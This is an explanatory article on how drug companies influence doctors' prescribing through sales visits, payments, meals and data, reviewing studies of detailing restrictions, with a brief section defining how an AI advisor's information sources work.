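# Pharmaceutical detailing and the steering of trusted advisors, from doctors to AI

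## How drug companies inform doctors

Drug companies try to persuade doctors to prescribe their products. Their best-known method is detailing, in which sales representatives visit doctors to promote particular drugs. Detailing began in the 19th century and took its modern form in the 1940s, according to the review *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*. Companies now supplement these visits with research funding, courses, dinners, free samples and messages inside medical software.

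A drug company gains each time a doctor prescribes its drug. The doctor chooses the drug but neither takes it nor pays for it. The patient takes it, the patient or an insurer pays, and neither can easily check the doctor's choice. A patient who recovers on an expensive pill cannot tell whether a cheap one would have worked as well, and the insurer receives the bill but doesn't see the consultation. In *Following the Script* (2007), Fugh-Berman, a physician who studies drug marketing, and Ahari, a former sales representative, contrast this with door-to-door vacuum cleaner sales, where the salesman tries to persuade the person who will pay. In medicine the doctor controls access to the drug, so the company tries to persuade the doctor.

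Doctors have reason to listen to drug companies, because the firm that developed a new drug usually knows more about it than anyone else. The industry describes promotion as a form of teaching. Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues (2010), in *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost*, quote its stated aim to "inform healthcare professionals about the benefits and risks of our products". In an industry survey that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, more than half of high-prescribing doctors named sales representatives as their main source on new drugs. They also quote James Reidy, another former representative, who wrote that the job was officially to provide product information and answer questions, but that the unofficial and more accurate description was "Change the prescribing habits of physicians."

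### The channels

Drug companies tell doctors about a new drug through eight main channels, listed below in roughly the order companies use them. Several operate at the same time once the drug is on sale.

- Sponsored trial: the company pays for a clinical trial of its own drug, and the doctors who enrol patients gain experience of using it.
- Journal article: a medical journal prints the results, unless the company withholds or recasts the unfavourable ones, which is selective publication.
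- Paid expert speaker: the company pays a respected specialist to present the drug to colleagues, often with material the company prepared.
- Company-funded course: the company gives a grant to an education firm, which runs classes that doctors attend to keep their knowledge current.
- Sales visit: a representative calls at the surgery or hospital to talk about the drug, which makes it a detailed drug.
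- Free sample: the representative leaves packs for patients to start on, and those patients usually go on to a prescription for the same product.
- Meal: the company buys lunch or dinner for doctors and their staff, usually with a talk about the drug.
- Software prompt: an advertisement or alert appears in the program the doctor uses to prescribe, sometimes as part of clinical decision support, which is software that offers a clinician advice about a patient's care.

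A journal, a senior colleague, a course and a sales representative may all recommend the same drug, and a doctor can mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when one company has paid for all of them. *Quantifying Industry Spending on Promotional Events Using Open Payments Data* describes, for example, how the manufacturer of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, paid physicians to speak to their peers and also funded courses through grants to outside education companies. A team led by the nursing researcher Quinn Grundy counted more than 1.1 million industry-sponsored events for American health professionals in a single year, according to the University of Toronto's *Pharma companies sponsored over a million events for U.S. health professionals*.

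### What companies spend

US drug and device companies must report what they give to clinicians and teaching hospitals in Open Payments, a public database run by the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS's *Data Overview* lists a total of $14.67 billion for 2025, the latest official figure. The 2024 total was about $13.2 billion, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*. Of the 2025 total, $9.50 billion was for research and $1.25 billion was ownership or investment interests. The remaining $3.92 billion was "general payments", which include speaking fees, consulting fees and meals, but also royalties and licence fees, which are not marketing. The database shows at least one payment for 667,898 physicians.

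Open Payments does not cover the wages of the sales force, and researchers have to use commercial data to study visits and samples. Schwartz and Woloshin (2019) used such data in *Medical Marketing in the United States, 1997-2016*. Their figures are dated, since they end in 2016, but they show how the spending was divided. Companies spent $20.3 billion on marketing to professionals that year, up from $15.6 billion in 1997 (in 2016 dollars). Of the 2016 total, $13.5 billion went on free samples and $5.6 billion on sales visits. Another $979 million, about a twentieth, went to doctors and teaching hospitals for talks, meals and similar items connected with particular drugs. Advertising in medical journals fell from $744 million in 1997 to $119 million in 2016.

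Other estimates differ from these. *Persuading the Prescribers* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2013) put marketing to US physicians at more than $24 billion in 2012, while Spurling and colleagues cite $57.5 billion for all US drug promotion in 2004. *Physician Perspectives on Pharmaceutical Promotion* (Mooney, Austad and colleagues, 2025) gives more than $35 billion a year for all drug marketing, including advertising to the public. The gaps are too wide to reflect real changes in spending, so the estimates must count different things and don't show a trend over time. Digital advertising is a newer and small part of the spending. *Physician Marketing 2025* (Leventhal, 2025) forecast that health and drug marketers would spend $2.11 billion in 2025 on digital advertising to businesses and professionals, 10.7% more than the year before.

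Schwartz and Woloshin also cite a 2001 analysis in which a dollar spent on sales visits returned about two dollars overall and ten for new branded drugs. That estimate is old, and companies can better judge whether their spending pays off by looking up what each doctor prescribed after the visits.

### How companies see which doctors respond

Pharmacies keep a record of every prescription they fill, and most sell those records. Fugh-Berman and Ahari describe how this trade worked in the mid-2000s. Data firms bought the records without patients' names. Many records identified the prescriber only by a licence or registration number, so the firms matched the numbers to names using a physician database licensed from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation. The AMA earned more than $44 million from database products in 2005. Drug companies then ranked doctors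 from one to ten by how much they prescribed, and their representatives gave the highest-ranked doctors more attention and better presents.

IMS Health was then the largest of these data firms. Its successor, IQVIA, still sells prescribing data, matching more than a million US prescribers with their prescriptions every week. IQVIA's *Xponent* (2024), a fact sheet for customers, says the product can show, among other things, how each doctor's prescribing changed after a promotion. It also suggests basing representatives' pay on prescription volume and market share, the share of all prescriptions in a drug class that goes to one drug. IQVIA's *Xponent (XPO) And Xponent Family* (2026) says the data cover about 94% of retail prescriptions. The firm estimates the rest from nearby pharmacies, so the figure for any one doctor contains some error. Customers are not allowed to discuss the data with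 doctors.

A representative can therefore arrive knowing which rival products a doctor favours and whether the last visit made a difference. The doctor doesn't know how the company has classed the practice or what has worked on similar colleagues. Fugh-Berman and Ahari describe how representatives also note the family photographs or the tennis racquet in an office and type the details into a database after the visit. They argue that if detailing were education, companies would offer it to all doctors and not only to those who affect market share. An educator with a limited budget might also begin with the doctors who prescribe most, which weakens this argument, but an educator would look for doctors who prescribe badly. The industry articles they quote instead sort doctors by loyalty, price sensitivity and readiness to adopt a new brand, and one uses the term "hidden gems" for low prescribers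 who might respond to marketing. Ahari's account is an insider's testimony and both authors are open critics of the trade, but the data firm's own sales material supports them on this point.

Attempts to cut the supply of data have had limited success. Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont restricted the sale or use of prescriber records for marketing without the doctor's consent, partly because they hoped less effective detailing would lead to more generic prescriptions and lower costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* describes how the US Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law in 2011 as a restriction on speech. Doctors can still opt out individually. The AMA's *Ensuring physician database privacy* describes a programme, in place since 2006, that lets physicians keep their prescribing data from sales representatives. According to Fugh-Berman and Ahari, company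 staff above the representative's direct manager kept full access when the programme began. Since 2024, IQVIA has also had to mask certain prescribers who opt out under a California privacy law.

### What doctors think of their own susceptibility

The best-known survey on this question is small. In *Of principles and pens* (2001), Steinman and colleagues surveyed first- and second-year internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) at one university programme, and 105 of 117 replied. Asked about drug company marketing, 61% thought it had no effect on what they themselves prescribed, while just 16% thought the same of other doctors. At least 45% must therefore have thought that other doctors were influenced but they themselves were not.

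Some of those residents may have been right about themselves, since a survey of opinions cannot show who was influenced, but they could hardly all have been exceptions. Their conduct also did not always follow their principles. The thirteen residents who considered free conference lunches inappropriate had all accepted them, and so had the eighteen who considered pens inappropriate accepted pens. Residents also judged promotions more by price than by content. The typical resident approved of all the inexpensive items on the list but only 60% of the expensive ones, while educational value made almost no difference (80% against 75%).

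The 2001 survey covered only one residency programme, but other surveys had similar results. Spurling and colleagues and, later, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) both cite several in which doctors denied any influence or saw it only in other doctors. *Changes in Japanese physicians' relationships with the pharmaceutical industry* describes a 2008 national survey in which many physicians valued what representatives told them and thought that neither the conversations nor the gifts affected them. Prescription records are better evidence of influence than doctors' opinions, and 15 of the 19 studies that Brax and colleagues reviewed consistently linked contact with companies to more, worse or costlier prescribing.

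In a survey of 2,608 practising physicians that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, about three quarters found drug representatives' information very or somewhat useful, but only 9% called it very accurate. Mooney and colleagues found similarly mixed views more recently. They surveyed 291 medical students and residents in 2011 and asked the same people the same questions in 2024. The share who agreed that physicians can get useful information from marketing rose from 66.3% to 76.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that marketing contacts threaten trust in medicine rose from 5.6% to 14.5%. Gifts did not become less common as this concern grew, with about 44% of the group reporting them in the first survey and 47% in the second. Only a third of those invited in 2024 took part, and academic researchers were over-represented.

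### False claims, selected facts, gifts and payments

Discussions of drug promotion often fail to distinguish between false information, true but selected information, gifts, and payment to the advisor. A doctor can encounter all four at a single sponsored dinner. The company gives the audience a free meal and pays a colleague of theirs to speak. The slides may show only the trials with favorable results, and the speaker may add a claim that no trial supports.

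False information is the easiest kind to punish because a regulator can check it against the evidence. Schwartz and Woloshin counted 103 settlements since 1997 in which drug companies paid more than $11 billion over deceptive marketing or the promotion of off-label use, which is prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. The count mixes two offences, since an off-label claim can be true. Routine policing has become rarer. Between 1997 and 2016, the number of promotional items that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration rose from 34,182 to 97,252, while the number of letters the agency sent about misleading marketing fell from 156 to 11. Schwartz and Woloshin read this as a sign of limited oversight, though a decline in misleading advertising could also explain it.

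Everything a representative tells a doctor may be accurate, and the doctor may still be misled because the representative never mentioned a disappointing trial or a cheaper rival drug. Checking the accuracy of the claims would not reveal the omission. Fugh-Berman and Ahari describe how representatives give sceptical doctors reprints from medical journals. The articles are genuine, but the company chose them. To correct for that, the doctor would have to know what other evidence exists, which takes the reading time that the representative offers to save.

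Industry payments include anything of value a company gives a doctor, from a sandwich to a speaking fee. Gifts can influence doctors even though they contain no claims that anyone could check. A pen or a mug keeps a drug's name on the desk, and lunch for the staff gets the representative through the door and creates some sense of obligation. Fees for talks or advice go further, because they give the doctor an income that may depend on staying in the company's favour. Speaking fees alone came to $381 million in 2016, according to Schwartz and Woloshin. Doctors who accept no payments can still be misled by reprints chosen to favour a company's drug.

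### Where an AI advisor's information comes from

An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult for recommendations. It usually runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of existing writing to produce text. That training text, which can include journal articles, websites and advertisements, gives the model its general knowledge up to a cut-off date. Many systems add retrieval, which means they search for documents, such as recent papers or web pages, and pass them to the model before it answers. The operator, the business that offers the service, can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with the user's question and that the user usually never sees. Connected tools, such as a drug-interaction checker or a product catalogue, supply more information while the model produces its reply. An interested party is anyone who would gain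 from particular advice and can influence the information the advisor uses. Such a party might publish pages that end up in the training text or the search results, pay the operator to change the instructions, or own the catalogue.

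## Academic hospitals that restricted sales visits

### What happens in a sales visit

In a lawsuit, a whistleblower accused Parke-Davis, the maker of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, of promoting it for off-label uses. Lawyers in the case subpoenaed forms that Verispan, a market research company, had paid doctors to fill in after each visit from a sales representative. The forms gave the public a written record of visits that outsiders rarely see. In *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin*, Steinman, Harper and colleagues (2007) analysed the forms for 116 visits, mostly from 1996, to 97 doctors. The median visit lasted five minutes. Representatives gave or promised free samples in 39% of visits, and in 38% the main message the doctor recorded included an off-label use. Regulators had approved gabapentin only as an add-on treatment for partial seizures, yet more than half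 of the visits were to doctors who were not neurologists.

Doctors rated 65% of the visits as highly informative. After 46% of the visits, they said they would prescribe or recommend gabapentin more often, and none planned to use it less. Plans to prescribe more were about as common after off-label messages as after approved ones. Doctors who met the representative in a group of two or three were more likely to plan an increase than doctors who met one alone, perhaps because a colleague's interest influenced them. The forms record intentions, not prescriptions, and they come from paid volunteers describing one aggressive campaign. They also don't cover doctors who received no visits, so there is nothing to compare the 46% with.

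Samples remain in the doctor's office after the representative leaves. *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians*, a synthesis of earlier research, quotes a doctor who used to give drugs from the sample closet to patients short of money: "I would reach for the best non-steroidal that was in there." The doctor had hesitated to give up the closet but later thought it was the right decision. Some representatives also advise doctors about individual patients. In *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*, the former representative Kathleen Slattery-Moschkau describes doctors who brought patients' charts to her and asked how to treat them. She had no background in science, and neither did most of the representatives she knew.

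### Companies visit the doctors who already prescribe

Doctors who see many representatives tend to prescribe more of the promoted drugs. The visits may cause this, but the pattern could also appear if visits had no effect, because companies send their representatives to the heaviest prescribers. Doctors who are keen on new drugs may also be more willing to see representatives. Researchers can adjust for a doctor's specialty or number of patients, but not easily for enthusiasm for new drugs.

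Most of the research has this weakness. In a search that ran to early 2008, Spurling and colleagues found 58 studies of how information from drug companies relates to prescribing. Of the 29 that examined sales visits, 17 found only increases in prescribing of the promoted drug, and none found a decrease. Six had mixed results and five detected no significant relationship. The remaining study used no statistical test, and its results are hard to interpret. Spending on promotion of a drug fell to zero and prescriptions fell too, but most of both declines came after researchers had published evidence of problems with the drug.

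Estimates of the effect's size also varied widely. One analysis in the review covered 74,075 American doctors and three unnamed drugs. Each extra visit was associated with 1.56 new prescriptions for one drug, 0.32 for another and 0.15 for the third. Several studies found that each further visit added less than the last. Spurling and colleagues decided against publishing a single average because the results differed so much that it would have described few real campaigns.

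Ten of the 58 studies measured the quality of prescribing, such as by checking doctors' choices against guidelines or an expert panel's opinion. Nearly all the results showed worse prescribing or no detectable difference. For example, Dutch general practitioners who saw representatives more often followed prescribing guidelines less closely. The one favourable result came from a company-sponsored talk on Lyme disease, not a sales visit. Hospital residents who attended were more likely to choose the sponsor's drug for patients with a heart complication, for whom it was appropriate. But none of the 22 who attended chose a suitable oral antibiotic for mild Lyme disease, compared with 21% of the 53 who did not attend. The talk seems to have promoted the sponsor's drug whether or not patients needed it.

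The review could not establish that visits caused any of this. It included only two randomised trials, and neither tested ordinary promotion. In a British trial, representatives worked with a local health authority to promote a cheaper ulcer drug. In a Canadian one, a university trained representatives to encourage better use of antibiotics for ear infections. Neither trial detected an effect on prescribing. None of the 58 studies measured patient outcomes, so the review also could not show whether the extra prescriptions helped or harmed patients. Spurling and colleagues nonetheless advised doctors to avoid promotional information until someone shows a net benefit. That advice depends partly on a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof.

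Comparing the same prescribers at different times gives somewhat better evidence. One American study in the review followed prescriptions for three antibiotics in 1988 as promotion stopped and started. Prescriptions for one of them, ceftazidime, fell by 27.7% when representatives stopped promoting it and rose by 10% when they resumed. But the company chose when to promote, and may have picked times when demand was already likely to rise.

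### Larkin's study of nineteen centres

Between 2006 and 2012, some American academic medical centres (hospitals tied to medical schools) restricted visits by sales representatives. The hospitals, rather than the drug companies, made this change, and it applied to light and heavy prescribers alike. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, used these policies to test the effect of detailing. They compared 2,126 doctors at 19 centres in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania with 24,593 doctors whose workplaces had no such policy. The data covered about 16 million prescriptions for 262 drugs in eight classes. According to Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* (2017), the comparison doctors came from the same areas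 and had the same age and specialty and similar prescribing habits.

Larkin and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in prescribing among the comparison doctors from the change among the doctors under the policy. Simply comparing prescribing before and after each policy would have been misleading, because a detailed drug can lose market share without any policy when patents expire, insurers change what they cover or new drugs arrive. In an invented example, the average detailed drug loses 3 percentage points of market share at the restricting centres and 1.33 points among the comparison doctors. The method would treat 1.33 points of the loss as a change that would have happened anyway and attribute the other 1.67 to the policy.

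Detailed drugs lost an estimated 1.67 points (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), while drugs that representatives were not promoting gained 0.84 points. The two figures need not cancel out because each is an average per drug, not a total.

Before the policies, the average detailed drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class, so a drop of 1.67 percentage points meant losing 8.7% of its share. The average non-detailed drug started at 14.2% and gained about 5.9% of that, although Psychiatric News gives the relative increase as 5.6%. More than 95% of the non-detailed drugs were generics, so doctors were largely moving from brands to cheaper medicines. I.M. Matters' *Restrictions on drug detailing may lead to less prescribing* (2017) quotes the researchers' estimate that generics cost 80% to 85% less on average, and that the detailed drugs in the study earned their makers more than $60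 billion in 2010. A shift of a few per cent in a market that size is a lot of money, but the study did not calculate actual savings.

Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups of doctors would have changed in parallel without the policies, which nobody can observe. The 19 policies began at different times, so a single national event is unlikely to have produced the result. But the centres chose to adopt their policies, and a hospital that restricts representatives may also be encouraging generics in other ways. The estimated effect of the restriction would then include the effect of those other measures. Rea (2017), in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, quotes Larkin as saying that the study "cannot definitively prove a causal link" but that, without a randomised trial, the evidence is as definitive as possible. *Mapping the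 Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* describes the result as a direct causal link, which is more than Larkin claimed.

The National Institute of Mental Health funded the work. CVS Caremark, a pharmacy company, supplied the data and employed two of the authors.

According to Larkin, representatives continued to call at all 19 centres, so the estimate does not show what would happen if visits stopped. Larkin also reported that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts, and took this as a sign that the gifts themselves influence doctors. But the design cannot separate the effect of the gifts from that of the visits, because many centres restricted both.

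### Where the policies made no difference

The fall in prescribing of detailed drugs was statistically significant at only nine of the 19 centres, and it varied by drug class. I.M. Matters reports that detailed drugs for insomnia, acid reflux and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) each lost more than five percentage points, while those for depression, high blood pressure and high cholesterol lost between 0.84 and 2.32 points. Diabetes drugs and antipsychotics showed no significant change. Visits may still influence how doctors treat diabetes or psychosis, since the study could have missed a small effect.

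Prescribing changed more often at centres with stricter policies. Eleven centres restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and set up a way to enforce the rules. Eight of them saw a significant change in prescribing, compared with one of the other eight centres. If strictness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifty. According to ENTtoday, the most stringent policies kept salespeople out of patient care areas, required them to register and take training, and penalised both representatives and doctors who broke the rules.

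It is harder to say which part of a strict policy makes it effective, because the strict centres had all three elements. They may also have had leaders who cared more about the problem, and some may have employed more of the doctors in the study, which would make a change easier to detect. Enforcement is a plausible candidate, because doctors often don't know their own institution's rules. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites interviews with clinical researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, in which fewer than half could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest policy.

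Opioid prescribing at academic centres followed a similar pattern. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a systematic review, summarises a 2020 study in which bans on representatives were associated with a 4.7% fall in the volume of opioids prescribed, though the statistical support was weak. Centres that combined a ban with limits on gifts, speaking fees and consulting fees, and a requirement to disclose payments, had an 8.8% fall, with much stronger statistical support.

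There is less evidence from ordinary clinics. Alkhaled, Kahale and colleagues found only four studies of practising doctors that met the criteria for their review, *Legislative, educational, policy and other interventions targeting physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies*. One was the British trial with the health authority. The other three examined restrictions on visits, samples or promotional material, and each found some change in prescribing. At an Australian practice that limited visits, generics rose from 4% of prescriptions to about 8%, but the study had only 14 participants and no comparison group.

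The largest of the three studies suggests that restricting sales visits may not save money, because doctors who stop prescribing a promoted brand do not always switch to a generic. An Oregon clinic stopped seeing representatives and accepting samples, and researchers compared its insurance claims with those of patients elsewhere in the state. The use of promoted drugs fell by 1.4%, but the use of other branded drugs rose by 3.0%, and the average cost of a prescription went up by about five dollars.

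### Doctors who trained under gift restrictions

Restrictions in medical school could have a longer-lasting effect if they shape habits before a doctor begins to practise. King, Essick and colleagues tested this in 2013 with another difference-in-differences study, *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*. They identified 14 US medical schools that had restricted gifts from drug companies by 2004, and compared doctors who graduated under the rules, in 2003 or 2004, with doctors who graduated from the same schools before the rules began. The comparison group came from 20 schools that adopted a policy only in 2008, after all the doctors in the study had graduated.

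The researchers measured how often in 2008 and 2009 these doctors chose one of three newly marketed psychiatric drugs over older drugs in the same class. None of the three was a breakthrough. The table shows the new drug's share of prescriptions in the two classes where the researchers found an effect.

| New drug and type of school | Earlier graduates | Later graduates | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
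| Lisdexamfetamine (stimulant), early gift rules | 7.4% | 5.9% | −1.5 |
| Lisdexamfetamine, comparison schools | 8.3% | 9.1% | +0.8 |
| Paliperidone (antipsychotic), early gift rules | 1.7% | 0.5% | −1.2 |
| Paliperidone, comparison schools | 1.2% | 1.4% | +0.2 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives a fall of 2.3 points for the stimulant and 1.4 for the antipsychotic. King and colleagues reported their main results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the new drug with and without the policy. After adjusting for the doctor's sex, specialty and prescribing volume and for how the patient paid, they found a ratio of 0.44 for the stimulant and 0.25 for the antipsychotic. The unadjusted shares imply a ratio of only about 0.71 for the stimulant, so much of that result comes from the adjustments. They found no significant effect for the third drug, the antidepressant desvenlafaxine,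 and its ratio of 1.54 was in the opposite direction.

Longer exposure to the rules seemed to matter for the stimulant, where the odds ratio fell to 0.21 among doctors whose schools had adopted a policy by 2002. Many of the schools had acted because of state laws or military regulations, which makes it less likely that they simply had more sceptical students. But the estimates are imprecise. Only 102 doctors in the study prescribed the antipsychotic, and the confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.07 to 0.85. The study also could not separate the effect of the rules on students from that of the teaching that came with them, and it had no data on the restrictions the doctors met later in their training.

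### The case for letting representatives in

Drug companies argue that doctors who see no representatives will learn about useful new drugs later. Some independent evidence supports this. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found lower and slower uptake in places that restricted visits or marketing, especially in primary care. All three drugs King and colleagues studied were reworked versions of existing products, so a little delay probably did patients no harm. They acknowledged that the same reluctance could hold back a drug that was a real improvement.

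The most direct evidence for the industry's side comes from a study that AstraZeneca paid for, described in Policy & Medicine's *Study Shows Restricting Sales Reps Access May Be Dangerous to Your Health* (2012). The economist George Chressanthis led the study while working at AstraZeneca. Three co-authors were consultants from ZS Associates, the firm that compiled the data on how easily representatives could see each doctor. The researchers sorted tens of thousands of doctors by that measure and looked at how they responded to three pieces of news about drugs.

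Sitagliptin, the first in a new class of diabetes drugs, launched in 2006. Doctors in the offices that were hardest for sales representatives to enter took 4.6 times as long to adopt it as doctors in offices with medium access. In 2007 the US regulator required a prominent warning about heart failure on another diabetes drug, rosiglitazone. Doctors in the hardest offices to enter took four times as long to cut back on it as those in the next group. If the lack of visits caused that delay, keeping representatives out exposed some patients to a risky drug for longer.

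There are good reasons to doubt that limits on visits caused the differences in prescribing that the study found. It compared doctors who saw representatives with doctors who did not, so it has the same selection problem as the studies that blame visits for bad prescribing. A doctor who turns representatives away may be busier or more cautious about changing any treatment. Access also mattered much less for the response to bad news, accounting for only 1.9% of what the model explained about the retreat from rosiglitazone, compared with 16% for the uptake of sitagliptin. The paper itself notes that doctors hear about dangers from journals, regulators and colleagues.

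Spurling and colleagues also report some direct evidence on how well sales representatives deliver warnings. A US regulator made the manufacturer of the painkiller propoxyphene warn doctors about the drug's risks through letters and sales visits. Use of the drug, already falling by about 8% a year, kept falling at the same rate, and refill and overdose rates did not change. A company has little reason to train its representatives to sell less of a drug, and even representatives who try may not succeed in a five-minute visit.

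Sitagliptin is a better example for the industry, but the study did not measure patients' health, so it cannot show that anyone benefited from getting the drug sooner. Slow adoption harms patients when a new drug is better than the old ones, but protects them when the drug later turns out to be dangerous. In *The Evidence Supporting Sales Rep Access Restrictions to Physicians*, a later paper for the analytics company Axtria, Chressanthis criticises a pro-restriction study for not analysing health outcomes. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the AstraZeneca study and to Larkin's. NNLM, a US network of medical libraries, quotes Larkin's co-author Michael Schoenbaum naming effects on patients as an important next step for research.

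Economists have also tested whether visits inform doctors by looking at how much attention doctors pay to price, which should rise if they are better informed and fall if they have merely grown loyal to a brand. *Promotion of Prescription Drugs and its Impact on Physicians' Choice Behavior* concluded that visits and samples had a mostly informative effect, and Spurling and colleagues list it as finding that visits made doctors more sensitive to price. They also list a study of blood pressure drugs that found the opposite. A third study, covering more than half of the Dutch drug market, found that promotion as a whole made doctors less sensitive to price.

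Doctors disagree about restrictions. *Interaction and medical inducement* cites a German survey in which 52% of doctors said they would regret the end of sales visits and 45% supported it. In an editorial published with Larkin's study and quoted in Psychiatric News, Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley warned that restricting visits without replacing the education they provide "also has possible risks". They wanted other ways of teaching doctors about new drugs, such as visits from educators with nothing to sell, but noted that these remained largely untested in the United States.

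Regulators can instead allow the visits and control what representatives say. France tried this in 2004 with a charter that required representatives to give doctors approved product information. Brax and colleagues cite a report by the French health authority that found the charter ineffective and hard to supervise. After a scandal over the drug benfluorex, the French social affairs inspectorate recommended a ban on detailing. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, quotes the inspectorate as seeing "no alternative", given the results of earlier attempts at regulation.

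### Visits by screen

Representatives were losing access to American doctors well before video calls became routine. According to ZS Associates, the share of prescribers who were easy to see fell from about 74% in 2008 to about 55% in 2011. Companies responded partly by turning to digital channels. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a 2026 review, reports that many now combine in-person visits with digital contact. It concludes that digital tools let companies reach doctors more widely and for longer, but the personal relationship with the representative still has the most influence on what doctors intend to prescribe.

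A fall in office visits may overstate the fall in sales representatives' influence, because they can keep up relationships with doctors by phone or video. Larkin's prescription data end in June 2012, and the strictest policies in that study worked partly by keeping salespeople out of the places where doctors treat patients, a restriction that doesn't prevent video calls.

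## Meals and other payments to doctors

### A meal worth less than $20

Most payments from drug companies to American doctors are meals. In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020) counted nearly four million payments connected with particular drugs between 2013 and 2015. More than 95% were for food, and the average meal was worth $16. Doctors can afford a $16 lunch, so it is not obvious that accepting one would change how they treat patients.

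*Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals and physician prescribing* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared doctors who accepted meals from drug companies with doctors who did not. It linked payment records for the last five months of 2013 to prescriptions under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe* describes a sample of 279,669 doctors, each with more than 20 prescriptions in one of four drug classes, who together received 63,524 payments. 2 Minute Medicine's *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications* (2016) gives the number of doctors analysed as 155,849.

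The researchers chose the most-prescribed brand in each class and calculated an odds ratio for doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting it. The last column of the table illustrates what each ratio would mean for a doctor who would otherwise choose the drug for 10% of prescriptions in its class.

| Promoted drug | Alternatives | Odds ratio after one meal | Share, if otherwise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
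| Rosuvastatin (Crestor) | Other statins, for cholesterol | 1.18 | 11.6% |
| Olmesartan (Benicar) | Related blood pressure drugs | 1.52 | 14.4% |
| Nebivolol (Bystolic) | Other beta-blockers | 1.70 | 15.9% |
| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) | Related antidepressants | 2.18 | 19.5% |

Doctors who accepted more meals, or meals costing over $20, generally favoured the promoted drug more strongly. The estimates adjust for the doctor's sex, specialty, location, type of practice, experience and prescribing volume, and for local household income. The large sample reduces random error, giving a 95% confidence interval of 2.13 to 2.23 for desvenlafaxine, but it does not correct for how companies choose which doctors to feed. DeJong and colleagues described their result as an association and not proof of cause.

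Cross-sectional studies compare different doctors over the same period, so they cannot show whether the meal or the prescribing came first. Most research on sales visits has the same problem. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that doctors who would later receive a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9% more of it, measured by cost, than doctors who never received one.

*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compared 102,590 doctors, matching those who received payments in 2016 with those who did not on their recorded characteristics. In 2017, the paid doctors averaged 57.8 more insulin claims each than the unpaid doctors. But their claims had grown by only 2.4 more than the unpaid doctors' since 2016, so about 55 of the extra claims were already there the year before. Earlier meals may have caused some of those 55, but anyone comparing only the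 2017 claims would attribute all of them to the 2016 payments.

*Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* found that the average claim cost $114 among prescribers who accepted gifts worth less than $500 a year, and $85 among those who accepted none. The authors conceded that companies might be targeting people who already prescribed expensive drugs, but argued that it hardly matters which came first, because gifts would still help maintain the habit. That doesn't follow, because a doctor who formed the habit without gifts might keep it without them.

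*Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. Thirty of the studies found that doctors who received payments prescribed more of the company's drug, prescribed more branded drugs or had higher prescribing costs. The pattern appeared across many specialties and drug classes, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. But companies may target doctors who already prescribe more of their drugs. Every study that compares paid with unpaid doctors has this problem, so their agreement does not show that the payments changed prescribing.

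### Prescribing before and after a first payment

Carey, Lieber and Miller dealt with targeting by comparing each doctor with the same doctor at an earlier date. They combined the payment records with the prescriptions of a 20% sample of people in Medicare's drug programme, month by month. Their data covered 574 promoted drugs, which makes the result more general than a study of one class. In simplified form, their model is:

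*prescribing = the doctor's usual level for that drug + the drug's national trend that month + the effect of being so many months before or after the first payment*

The model compares each doctor's prescribing with that doctor's usual level, so a habit of prescribing a lot of a drug is not counted as an effect of the payment. Doctors who never received a payment help to estimate the national trend. The months before the payment provide a check. If companies were picking doctors whose prescribing was already speeding up, the paid group's prescribing would grow faster than the unpaid group's before the payment.

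Prescribing in the two groups moved in parallel for the year before the payment and began to diverge in the month it was made. Over the next six months, the number of patients taking the promoted drug was about 2.2% higher than average. It stayed higher for around nine months and then returned to its earlier level. Over the first year, spending on the drug rose 7.6%, much more than the number of patients, mainly because the effect was concentrated in expensive drugs.

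These figures include the effect of all the payments a doctor received for the same drug over twelve months, not just a single lunch. Doctors who received a first payment received an average of 2.8 payments, counting the first. The figures may also include the effect of visits without a meal.

Payments of $20 or less raised spending by $11 a month in the first half-year, nearly as much as the $12 for payments of all sizes. Some states, such as Minnesota and Massachusetts, have banned payments above a certain value, but a cap that still permits an ordinary lunch would probably change little. The researchers roughly estimated that a year's visits and meals cost a company $596 per doctor and brought in $3,051, so even a 2% rise in a doctor's patients is enough to make the lunches profitable.

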